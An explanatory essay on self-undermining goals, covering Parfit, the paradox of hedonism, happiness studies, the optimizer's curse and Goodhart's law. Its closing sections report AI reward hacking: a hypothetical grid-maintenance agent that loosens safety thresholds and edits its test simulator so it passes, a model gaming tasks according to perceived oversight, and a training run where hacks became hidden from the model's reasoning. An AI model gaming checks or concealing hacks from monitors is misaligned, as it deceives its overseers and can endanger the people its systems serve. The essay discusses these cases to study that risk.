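# Self-undermining objectives and when agents have reason to restrain their own optimization

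## What does it mean for an objective to undermine itself?

A self-undermining objective is a goal that an agent achieves less well by pursuing it. Happiness is a familiar example, since people who think of little except their own happiness often end up with less of it than people absorbed in their work or in someone they love. Something similar happens when two rival countries each build weapons for safety and both end up poorer and no safer. An agent that notices this pattern faces the question of whether the goal itself gives it a reason to hold back, for example by accepting a limit, following a rule, or coming to want something else. Moral philosophers, decision theorists, game theorists and economists have all worked on parts of this question, mostly in their own terms.

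### Expected value and maximizing

An agent is anything that chooses between options to bring something about, such as a person picking a route to work or a chess program selecting a move. Its objective is what it is trying to achieve. Theorists often write the objective as a number the agent tries to make as large as possible, such as the minutes a commuter saves.

Agents seldom know for certain what their choices will lead to, so theorists rank options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives the example of a rescuer who can go west or east. Going west brings a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20. Going east saves 30 for certain. Going west has an expected value of 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40 lives saved, compared with 30 for going east.

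An agent maximizes an objective when it chooses the available option with the highest expected value by that objective. A rescuer who maximizes lives saved therefore goes west, despite knowing that this has a three in four chance of saving fewer people than going east. The definition doesn't require selfishness, so it covers the rescuer as well as a miser.

### When a theory defeats its own aims

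Parfit wrote about theories rather than objectives. A theory of rationality or morality gives people aims, and he asked what happens when people who adopt a theory achieve its aims less well. His main example was the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him.

In Parfit's terms, a theory is *indirectly individually self-defeating* if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He set aside cases where the fault lies with the person's incompetence, such as a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps landing in jail. Parfit was interested in someone who makes no mistakes. Every act of his is the best one open to him, but his disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, makes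 him worse off than he would have been with a different one. Parfit calls this disposition "never self-denying", meaning that the person never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who most wants to write the best books she can. She finds the work rewarding because she cares so much, but for the same reason she works until she collapses and then becomes depressed. If she eased off, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. If happiness is all that makes a life go well, each bout of overwork is therefore a mistake by her own standard. But she could stop overworking only by caring much less about her books, and then she would be bored, which is worse. So she is better off keeping a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interest.

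Parfit's other case is a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying her would only make him worse off, so he will not pay if he is never self-denying. He knows this and she can see it in his face, so she leaves him in the desert for the night. If he were disposed to keep his promises, he would have gotten home and paid her. Unlike Kate's problem, which would arise even if she were alone, his arises only because another person can see what he is like.

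Parfit thought that none of this shows the Self-interest Theory is false. He argued that a bad effect counts against a theory when it comes from people doing what the theory recommends. The Self-interest Theory recommends whatever will make one's life go best, which includes changing one's motives as well as choosing one's acts. It therefore recommends that Kate keep her devotion to her books and that the driver make himself trustworthy. If someone could change but remains never self-denying and suffers for it, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring his advice to move to a healthier climate.

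Parfit addressed the case of people who cannot change by imagining a world that Satan runs. Satan knows which theory is the best one, and he arranges things so that anyone who believes it does badly by its own standard. People in that world would be better off believing something else. The theory would still be the best one, because the harm would come from Satan's interference and not from a fault in the theory.

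Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, thought this was too lenient on the Self-interest Theory. As Parfit states it, the theory ranks dispositions as well as acts, and it ranks being never self-denying as the supremely rational disposition. A person who cannot lose this disposition may do worse because of it, even though he is as rational in his acts and character as the theory allows anyone to be. Adams asks why that is not a failure in the theory's own terms. He adds that a person who cares about being rational may stop caring on learning that it would be rational to try not to have the most rational character.

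The objection has force against a theory that praises a disposition, but much less against a bare objective. An objective such as "make this number large" doesn't specify which character it is rational to have, so an agent with only an objective can treat its own motives as one more thing to adjust.

If the adjustment has to reach as far as beliefs, the theory becomes *self-effacing*: it tells people to believe some other theory. Parfit's example supposes that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made everyone transparent. Nobody would then make agreements with people who break their word when it pays, and each person would gain by becoming trustworthy. Suppose also that no one could become trustworthy while still thinking it irrational to keep a costly promise. The Self-interest Theory would then recommend getting rid of one's belief in the Self-interest Theory, perhaps with the help of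 a hypnotist who also wipes out the memory of the treatment. Everybody would have followed the theory and nobody would believe it. Parfit found this convoluted but harmless, since a theory can be true and bad to believe. (He raised the same possibility for consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever makes outcomes best. He also denied, against philosophers such as David Gauthier, that the usefulness of the new belief would show it to be correct.)

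### The prisoner's dilemma

Kate and the driver suffer because of what they are like, but in cases involving at least two people, the harm can come from their acts. Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims will be achieved less well than if no one had. The word "successfully" rules out harm caused by error or bad luck.

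The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately about a joint crime. Parfit also gives a version without the prison, in which each of two people can either keep a benefit for himself or give the other person a greater one. Let the smaller benefit be worth 1 and the greater 2. The two cannot communicate, and neither one's choice affects the other's, now or later. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

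| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You keep** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person gives, you get 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If the other person keeps, you get 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. If you think the other person will give with probability *q*, the expected value of keeping is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, and the expected value of giving is 2*q*. Keeping is therefore better by 1 whatever *q* is. Two people who each maximize their own payoff will both keep and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both gave.

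The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels temptation (here 3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker (0).

Parfit again denied that the case refutes the Self-interest Theory. Each person who keeps does better for himself than he would have done by giving. The other person's choice makes him worse off, but the theory is about individual rationality and doesn't imply that other people's self-interest will be good for him. If the two were choosing a code of conduct for schools to teach, then according to the theory they should vote for some version of morality rather than the theory itself, but that is a different choice from the one each faces alone.

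*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) defends the more general claim that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory about what people ought to do. A self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. Fullhart also notes that indirect self-defeat can come simply from poor information or from limits on how well people process it, while direct self-defeat arises even among ideal reasoners who know all the relevant facts. Better reasoning may therefore prevent some indirect self-defeat, but two perfect maximizers in the table above would still get 1 each.

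Parfit thinks two people rarely face such a choice, because they usually meet again, and then it is no longer clear that either gains by keeping. The structure is common when many people are involved. He describes poor fishermen whose fish stocks are declining. Each can feed his children slightly better by not restricting his catch, whatever the others do, but if none of them restricts his catch, all the children go much hungrier than if all the fishermen do.

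If "keep" is removed for both players in the table, each gets 2 instead of 1. If it is removed for only one player and the other still keeps, the restricted player's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the other's rises to 3. Each player would therefore welcome a limit that binds both, but would lose from a limit on himself alone unless the other player sees it and responds.

### Why fewer options should not help

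For an agent on its own there is a simple argument that restraint is pointless. Let *A* be the set of options open to the agent, let *B* be a smaller set made by removing some of them, and let *u*(*x*) be the expected value of option *x*. Then

max *u*(*x*) over *B* ≤ max *u*(*x*) over *A*.

If every option in *B* is also in *A*, then the best option in *B* is in *A* too, so the best option in *A* is at least as good. Suppose a commuter has routes that take 30, 35 and 50 minutes. Closing the slowest doesn't change her shortest commute, and closing the fastest adds five minutes to it, so no closure gets her to work sooner.

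In economists' standard model of a rational chooser, extra options never make her worse off. *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer's (2011) survey of models of self-control, describes a standard agent as one who values a menu, meaning a set of options from which she will choose later, at the value of its best item. Adding a worse menu to a better one makes no difference to her, so anyone who strictly prefers the smaller menu is not a standard agent. Yudkowsky explains the intuition in everyday terms in *Harmful Options* (2008), where he says that someone doing X who is offered a Y he knows to be worse can just go on doing X. Even the social theorist Jon Elster, whose chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) is about why people bind themselves, treats wanting more options as the normal case, since most people would rather have more money than less, and more jobs to choose from.

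The inequality is arithmetic, so no example could disprove it, but it may not apply to the agent's situation. It applies only if every option keeps its value when the set of options or the agent's character changes, and only if the agent picks the best option. Five assumptions together guarantee these conditions. An agent can benefit from restraining itself only where at least one of the five is false, and the questions below cover them in turn.

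Kate's case violates the assumption that the agent's motive does not affect the outcome. A day of writing is worth more to a writer who works for the sake of the book than to one who works for the pleasure, so its value to Kate depends on why she does it.

Another assumption is that the agent measures its objective correctly. Imagine a head teacher who wants children to learn and uses their test scores as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for learning. If she forbids her staff to drill pupils on past papers, the highest achievable score may fall, but the children may learn more. The inequality still holds, but it applies to the scores she measures rather than the learning she wants.

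The argument also depends on later choices serving the same objective as the present one. Lipman and Pesendorfer mention a dieter who favours high-calorie meals whenever they are on the menu, and so avoids menus that contain them. Fullhart discusses a starker case, in which a Russian nobleman is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift looks best to him when he makes it, but the two cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. He is in a prisoner's dilemma with himself, and at 20 he would gladly remove his later option to give.

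Fourth, nobody reacts to what the agent is like or to what it could have done. The desert driver is a simple counterexample, since he loses his ride home merely because he might not pay. Cheung and Wang (2026) give a subtler one in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*. A physician sees an imperfect test report and then treats a patient, who is equally likely to be either of two types. If she can choose between an established and a standard treatment, her choices are worth 6 on average. Making an experimental treatment available as well raises this to 6.5. But once the patient's type is known, somebody will compare her choice with the best one she could have made. The average gap in value is 2 with the two-treatment menu and 3.5 with the three-treatment menu, because the experimental treatment works extremely well for one type and harms the other. If she suffers *K* in blame for each unit of that gap,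 the menus are worth 6 − 2*K* and 6.5 − 3.5*K*, so she prefers the two-treatment menu when *K* exceeds 1/3. The blame affects which menu she wants, but never which treatment she picks from a given menu. The calculation is the same if the blame is her own regret.

Reactions do not always favour the agent with fewer options. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* simulated two-player games in which a player with many options faced an opponent with few. Removing one of that player's options usually did not help the player, and was much more likely to help the opponent. How far this applies to real conflicts depends on whether they resemble the simulated games.

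The last assumption is that calculation is effortless and accurate. Yudkowsky grants that the intuition about ignoring a worse offer holds only for extremely idealized agents, because real ones use computing effort to compare options. If the winning move were the only legal one, an unbeatable chess program would need just one line of code. Adams doubted Parfit's claim that the Self-interest Theory is not too difficult to follow, because most people find it hard to know what will be best for them. Following some moral code might serve their own good more reliably than following their own judgement, but they might find this impossible to believe whenever the two disagreed.

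## Why do some goals recede when they are pursued directly?

Long before Parfit, writers on happiness noticed that people's motives can affect what they get. In sermons published in 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that happiness comes from getting things people want for their own sake, such as food or a friend's company, so someone who wanted only his own happiness would have nothing to be happy about. John Stuart Mill came to a similar view after falling into a depression at 20. He wrote in his autobiography that happy people focus on something other than their own happiness, and he warned, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Henry Sidgwick called the problem the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

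Butler argued that to be happy, a person needs desires for things other than happiness, though he can still want happiness very much. Mill went further and thought that merely checking whether one is happy is enough to end the happiness. Sidgwick was the most cautious of the three. He held only that a sensible pleasure-seeker will sometimes avoid thinking about pleasure, and he denied that the pursuit of pleasure has to fail.

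Happiness may not be the only goal like this. In the chapter *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, Elster (1983) describes mental and social states that arise only as by-products of actions people take for another purpose, because trying to produce these states prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity, since nobody is spontaneous while trying to be. His book *Sour Grapes* also discusses insomnia. A person who tries to fall asleep by clearing her mind has to concentrate on clearing it, which keeps her awake. In an article with the same title as the chapter, he compares a diarist who wants posterity to admire his sincerity with someone who wants to be famous as an anonymous donor.

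Elster thought people make two mistakes about states that recede when pursued directly. They try to bring these states about, and when they see one in somebody else, they assume the person aimed at it. A nervous speaker makes both mistakes by taking a colleague's ease for a technique and trying to copy it.

### How the pursuit gets in the way

Sleep is hard to pursue because trying to sleep takes up attention. Amusement seems similar. *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating* (Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which people who scrutinized their own amusement at cartoons found them less funny. The paper suggests that monitoring an experience leaves less attention for it, makes people less sensitive to its subtler pleasures, and prompts them to compare it with the better time they might be having.

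Parfit's writer, Kate, has a different problem. Even if she stopped checking her mood, she would enjoy her work only if she cared about her books. The numbers below are a hypothetical measure of her happiness.

| | Works to exhaustion | Stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares most about her books** | 7 | 9 |
| **Cares most about her happiness** | 2 | 4 |

The best outcome in the table is 9, but Kate cannot reach it, because a writer who cares that much about her books does not stop working in time. She can only choose between 7 and 4. Parfit adds that if her life goes well when she gets what she most wants, rather than when she is happy, overworking may not be a mistake, since it makes her books better.

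Reaching a goal can also depend on how other people judge the agent's motives, as it does for the driver in the desert, whose face reveals his intentions. Admiration is an everyday example. People admire a generous act partly because of what they think it shows about the giver. If he is plainly hoping for applause, they have another explanation for the gift and admire him less, even though the act may have been just as useful.

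### Trying to feel happy in the laboratory

Schooler and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of trying to be happy from those of monitoring happiness. Participants listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which the researchers chose because its discords make it hard to say whether the music is pleasant. One group only listened. Another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, and the last group did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after, and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile. Monitoring lowered happiness on both the rating scale and the face, while trying to be happy mainly lowered ratings of mood.

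The researchers called these results preliminary, and a draft of their chapter gives no sample size. They also suggested that the slider may have made people's reports more accurate rather than making people less happy. Listeners who had not kept track might have just assumed that the music had cheered them up.

Their other study was about New Year's Eve in 1999. In the last week of December, 475 people reported how they planned to celebrate and how much they expected to enjoy it, and over the next two months they reported how it had gone. The evening fell short of expectations for 83% of them. The average shortfall on a 10-point scale was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned none. People who expected to spend more time on preparations were also more disappointed, though expected spending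 made no clear difference. This is weak evidence for the paradox, because the study measured enjoyment minus expected enjoyment. High expectations leave more room for disappointment, and people who had them may still have enjoyed the night more than those who planned no celebration.

*Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) offers a more exact explanation. When people value a goal highly, they work harder for it, but they also judge their progress by a higher standard and so are more often disappointed. If the goal is happiness, the disappointment itself makes them less happy, whereas a student's disappointment at a grade does not lower the grade. The effect should appear mainly in pleasant situations, where people cannot blame their circumstances for how they feel.

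They first surveyed 59 women in Denver. Among those with little recent stress, the women who valued happiness more were much worse off on all four measures: the balance of good and bad moods, life satisfaction, psychological well-being and symptoms of depression. The standardized coefficients, for which 0 means no relationship, ranged in size from 0.59 to 0.76. Among women under high stress, the coefficients were all close to 0. A survey cannot show whether valuing happiness made the women worse off, since unhappy women may come to value happiness more.

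In the experiment, 69 women read a fake newspaper passage in which either happiness or making accurate judgments brings success, health and popularity. They then watched a two-minute film clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband losing his wife. Among the 35 who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a worse balance of positive to negative feelings, and the passage accounted for about 15% of the variation in that balance. They also gave lower ratings to two abstract shapes, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of mood. The passage made no clear difference to women who saw the sad clip.

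The women who had read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both clips, but trying harder was associated with feeling worse only during the happy one, so effort alone does not seem to have been the problem. They were also more disappointed with their own reactions to the skater (3.06 against 1.71 on a nine-point scale), and this disappointment statistically accounted for the difference in reported feelings. However, the researchers did not manipulate disappointment itself, and each group had fewer than 20 women, so the true size of the effect could be quite different.

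### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

The questionnaire that Mauss and colleagues used combined two attitudes. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues separated them in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), using five samples totaling 1,815 people. One is aspiring to happiness, measured by statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me." The other is concern about happiness, as in "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me."

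In the three samples where the researchers measured well-being, its average correlation with concern was −0.44, while its correlation with aspiration was close to zero, at −0.05. Once they held concern constant, people who aspired more to happiness had higher well-being. A general tendency to worry did not fully explain the results for concern, since 16 of the 20 links between concern and well-being remained after the researchers controlled for that tendency.

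One of the samples, of 159 women, kept diaries for eight days and described the best event of each day. Women who were more concerned about happiness felt worse about their own reactions to these events, and those who felt worse about their reactions had lower well-being six months later. None of this proves causation, but it fits the explanation given by Mauss and colleagues. Mauss, who also co-wrote the newer study, now recommends with her co-authors that researchers stop using the original questionnaire.

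Other results are mixed. Ferguson and Sheldon (2013), in *Trying to be happier really can work*, also tested the effect of trying to feel happier while listening to music. According to Pacific Standard's *Positive Intentions, Joyful Music Key to Happiness*, 167 students heard 12 minutes of either Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* or Copland's more tuneful *Rodeo*. Trying to feel better improved the mood of those who heard Copland but made no real difference to those who heard Stravinsky, so the drop that Schooler and colleagues had found did not reappear. In a second experiment, people who tried to become happier over five laboratory visits gained more happiness than people who only listened. The Psychologist noted that the first experiment did not measure change in mood, and that the comparison group in the second began slightly happier and so may have had less room to improve.

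Huang (2024), in *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, analysed surveys of 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. Those who valued happiness more generally had higher well-being, the opposite of the pattern in Denver. When people came to value happiness more, their life satisfaction a year later was no different, and they had more positive and more negative feelings. In *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, valuing happiness was associated with more negative feelings but not clearly with the other two measures of well-being.

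Culture may also matter. Zerwas and colleagues cite earlier research in which valuing happiness was linked to greater well-being in Russia and East Asia, apparently because people there thought of happiness in more social terms. *How to be happy from east to west* (Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues, 2024) also associates a sociable and flexible pursuit of happiness with higher well-being.

Mill's warning therefore seems too broad. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who keep judging whether they are happy enough spoil some of their good moments. Even that claim rests mostly on correlations and a few small experiments.

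### Keeping the goal and changing the method

Even if the paradox were as strong as Mill thought, it would show only that one way of pursuing happiness fails. It would not follow that anyone should give up wanting happiness, since a person who knows this can try another way.

Let *m* be an agent's motive and *a*(*m*) what the agent does when it has that motive. If the outcome depends on both, its value by the agent's objective is *u*(*a*(*m*), *m*). Let *d* be the motive of wanting the goal above everything else, and let *k* be some other motive. The paradox arises when

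*u*(*a*(*k*), *k*) > *u*(*a*(*d*), *d*).

For Kate, the inequality is 7 > 4. The same objective *u* appears on both sides, so the inequality gives her a reason to acquire or keep the motive *k*, but no reason to replace *u*. Parfit mentions ordinary ways people change their motives, including forming habits, changing jobs, moving house, reading certain books and having children. A person can do any of these for the sake of happiness and then get absorbed in the new job or the child.

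Elster considered the objection that some technique might produce by-product states indirectly. The objection seems right about sleep. Someone who takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep has brought about sleep on purpose, so only concentrating on sleep fails. The objection doesn't work for the famous anonymous donor, because a donor everybody knows about is not anonymous, whatever technique he used.

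There is some evidence that indirect pursuit works for happiness. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and found that those who prioritized positivity, which means arranging their lives around activities likely to bring good feelings, had higher well-being. Valuing happiness again went with worse outcomes. One statement researchers use to measure prioritizing positivity is "I structure my day to maximize my happiness." People who agree with it have hardly given up the goal. They seem to do their maximizing when they plan the day, and not while they are living it. (This too is a correlation, and happier people may find such days easier to arrange.)

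Someone who pursues a goal indirectly still has to check whether the method is working. Schooler and colleagues compare this problem to flying a plane on autopilot and occasionally taking the controls. People who never reflect on how they feel may not notice which activities make them happy, but constant reflection may make those activities less enjoyable. The philosopher Peter Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist similarly keeps a goal in the background.

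The method also has a drawback, which for Kate is overwork. Someone who could switch motives at will could avoid it.

### Would other agents have the same problem?

The disappointment that Mauss and colleagues describe arises only if the goal is a feeling and falling short of it produces another feeling. A chess program that rates its position after every move does not get discouraged and play worse when the rating is poor. Monitoring can still weaken its play by using computing time that could have gone into finding a better move, but this is an ordinary tradeoff, and the program can reduce the loss by checking less often.

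Kate's difficulty also comes from human psychology. People cannot become interested in a task just because interest would be useful, and they find a strong interest hard to set aside at bedtime. An agent that worked equally well whatever its motive would not face her choice. The anonymous donor's difficulty is logical, so any agent with the same wish would face it. Similarly, if an objective requires a gift to come from affection rather than calculation, no agent, however capable, can satisfy it with a calculated gift. Few objectives include such a condition. If an agent wants hungry people to eat, a calculated donation achieves as much as a heartfelt one.

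The driver's difficulty depends least on what kind of mind the agent has. It requires only that other agents can detect a motive and that their help depends on what they detect. A company that wants customers' trust only for profit can lose that trust if its customers find out, even though a company has no feelings to monitor. Becoming trustworthy would serve the company's goal, but so would hiding its motive better, as long as nobody found out.

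## When does optimizing an imperfect measure harder make the real result worse?

Kate, the writer in Parfit's example, could tell how happy she was, but many agents cannot observe the result they want and have to rely on an estimate or a proxy. The real result may then change differently from the measure.

Optimizing an imperfect measure harder can make the real result worse if the measure has larger errors for some options than for others, or if the best way to score well is to exploit the gap between the measure and the goal. If the errors are random and equally large for every option, the chosen option will tend to fall short of its score, but searching harder won't make the real result worse.

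### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A company choosing between investments usually picks the one with the highest estimated return. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen investment will on average return less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. An investment is more likely to be chosen if its return has been overestimated, so the chosen investment's estimate tends to be too high.

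Suppose every option has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among three options then averages 0.85. This average rises to about 1.5 with 10 options, 2 with 30 and 3.2 with 1,000. The agent gets 0 whichever option it chooses, so searching more options only increases its average overestimate.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of the general result. Let *μ* stand for an option's true value and *v* for its estimate. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate and *m* the option that is really best. Then *v*ₖ ≥ *v*ₘ and *μ*ₖ ≤ *μ*ₘ, so

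*μ*ₖ − *v*ₖ ≤ *μ*ₘ − *v*ₘ.

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the agent's surprise on learning what its choice is worth, so the surprise averages zero or less. The average is below zero whenever the agent has some chance of picking the wrong option.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which originally gave the disappointment at one standard deviation as 0.22.

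### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand about how good such options usually are. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected value is

*M* + (*v* − *M*) × *T* / (*T* + *S*),

where *M* is the average true value of such options, *T* is the variance of their true values and *S* is the variance of the error. The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to the average.

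Let *M* be 0 and *T* be 1. If every estimate has an error variance of 1, the correction halves them all, so estimates of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The agent expects less but makes the same choice. Now suppose that the estimate of 3 has an error variance of 4 and the estimate of 2 has an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the agent should switch to the option estimated at 2.

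A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box labeled 50.

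Unequal errors also explain how considering more options can make the result worse. Suppose an agent knows that one option is worth 1 and estimates the value of rivals that are actually worth 0, with the same errors as before. A single rival looks better than the known option 16% of the time, so an agent that trusts its estimates gets 0.84 on average. With ten rivals it gets 0.18, and with a hundred it gets almost nothing, whereas it would get 1 if it ignored the rivals.

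The agent would do equally well if it looked at the rival options and corrected the estimates, since it would then know that a high estimate for a rival is just noise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that an agent who makes the right correction is not disappointed on average, and that its choices are on average at least as good as they would be without the correction. Such an agent can keep maximizing, because the corrected estimates already account for the error.

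The correction depends on knowing how good the options usually are. An agent that overestimates how common excellent options are will correct too little. Another remedy is to make two independent estimates of each option, using one to choose and the other to predict the result. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back test data while choosing a model. The prediction is then unbiased, but the choice uses only part of the evidence. Rough corrections can still help. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes one tested at Meta that reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were substantially wrong.

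### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy can also fail in a more systematic way. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This could happen to the head teacher who judges learning by test scores. Suppose a few practice papers teach children something, but further ones take time away from lessons. If *h* hours of practice papers a week raise scores by 4*h* and change learning by 4*h* − *h*², the results are as follows.

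| Hours of practice papers | Change in score | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 |

Learning peaks at two hours, but scores keep rising at the same rate, so the head teacher can't detect the peak from them. Past data may not help either. If no school has ever set more than two hours, then higher scores have gone with more learning in every school on record, and she would have good evidence for her proxy up to the point where it fails.

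In AI, the equivalent is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by exploiting a loophole in how its designers defined or measured success. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. The agent's reward rises, but the grid is much closer to a serious blackout.

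The designers could fix this reward once they noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. But they worry that a complex environment has too many loopholes for anyone to list in advance, so a more capable agent will keep finding new ones.

Real systems do not always find loopholes by accident. According to *why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post on tests of several recent models, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability.

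An incident at Google shows how a measure of reward hacking can stop working. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

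If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. This was one small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cited the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

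Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that gaps like these are unavoidable. Designers cannot put everything they want into a formal objective. Even if they could, training would not produce a system that fully satisfies it, because the system has limited capacity, learns from limited data and stops training before it reaches the best solution. They argue that under strong optimization, such a gap plausibly means that improving the proxy further makes the real result worse. Nobody can tell beforehand at what point this will start, and losing control of a powerful system might be irreversible, so they want to limit how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

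Their argument is stronger on the need for a limit than on where to put it. Nobody can be sure that a given limit is low enough if the breaking point can't be located. Their claim that strong failure is the default also depends on the gap between goal and proxy not being of a harmless kind, which they think likely but do not prove for real systems.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

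Marklund and colleagues try to determine how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, a true reward function *r*\* represents a designer's preferences over outcomes with numbers from −1 to 1. The designer cannot write down *r*\* exactly, so they give the agent a proxy reward function *r̂*. After receiving *r̂*, the agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy, or overall way of acting, with the highest expected reward under *r̂*. Both functions depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

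Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent might act without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. It doesn't know enough to do much damage. They call the best expected true reward such an agent can achieve the "contemporary value", and also think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

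The other kind of agent understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. It might rearrange the world into whatever scores highest. The best expected true reward from doing this is the primordial value, which is assumed to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two. This definition is broad. If the threshold is as high as the contemporary value, doing slightly worse than an untrained system counts as a catastrophe.

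Their main theorem gives the minimum information that *r̂* must carry about *r*\* if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To find an outcome's attainability, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and average this over the environments the agent might turn out to be in. *D* measures how far the safety threshold is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If *t* is the threshold and *ε* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it, then

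*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*ε*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *ε*)).

A simple case shows why *p* matters so much. Suppose outcomes are randomly divided into 1/*p* groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer must finish the proxy before anyone knows which group that is, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. Knowing what is safe in one group doesn't help the designer identify what is safe in another, so with a million groups the designer has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes separately.

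Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the theorem's bound is prohibitive. The bound is on the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe an outcome in full. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for their coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe proxy infeasible. But if *t* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many training datasets contain.

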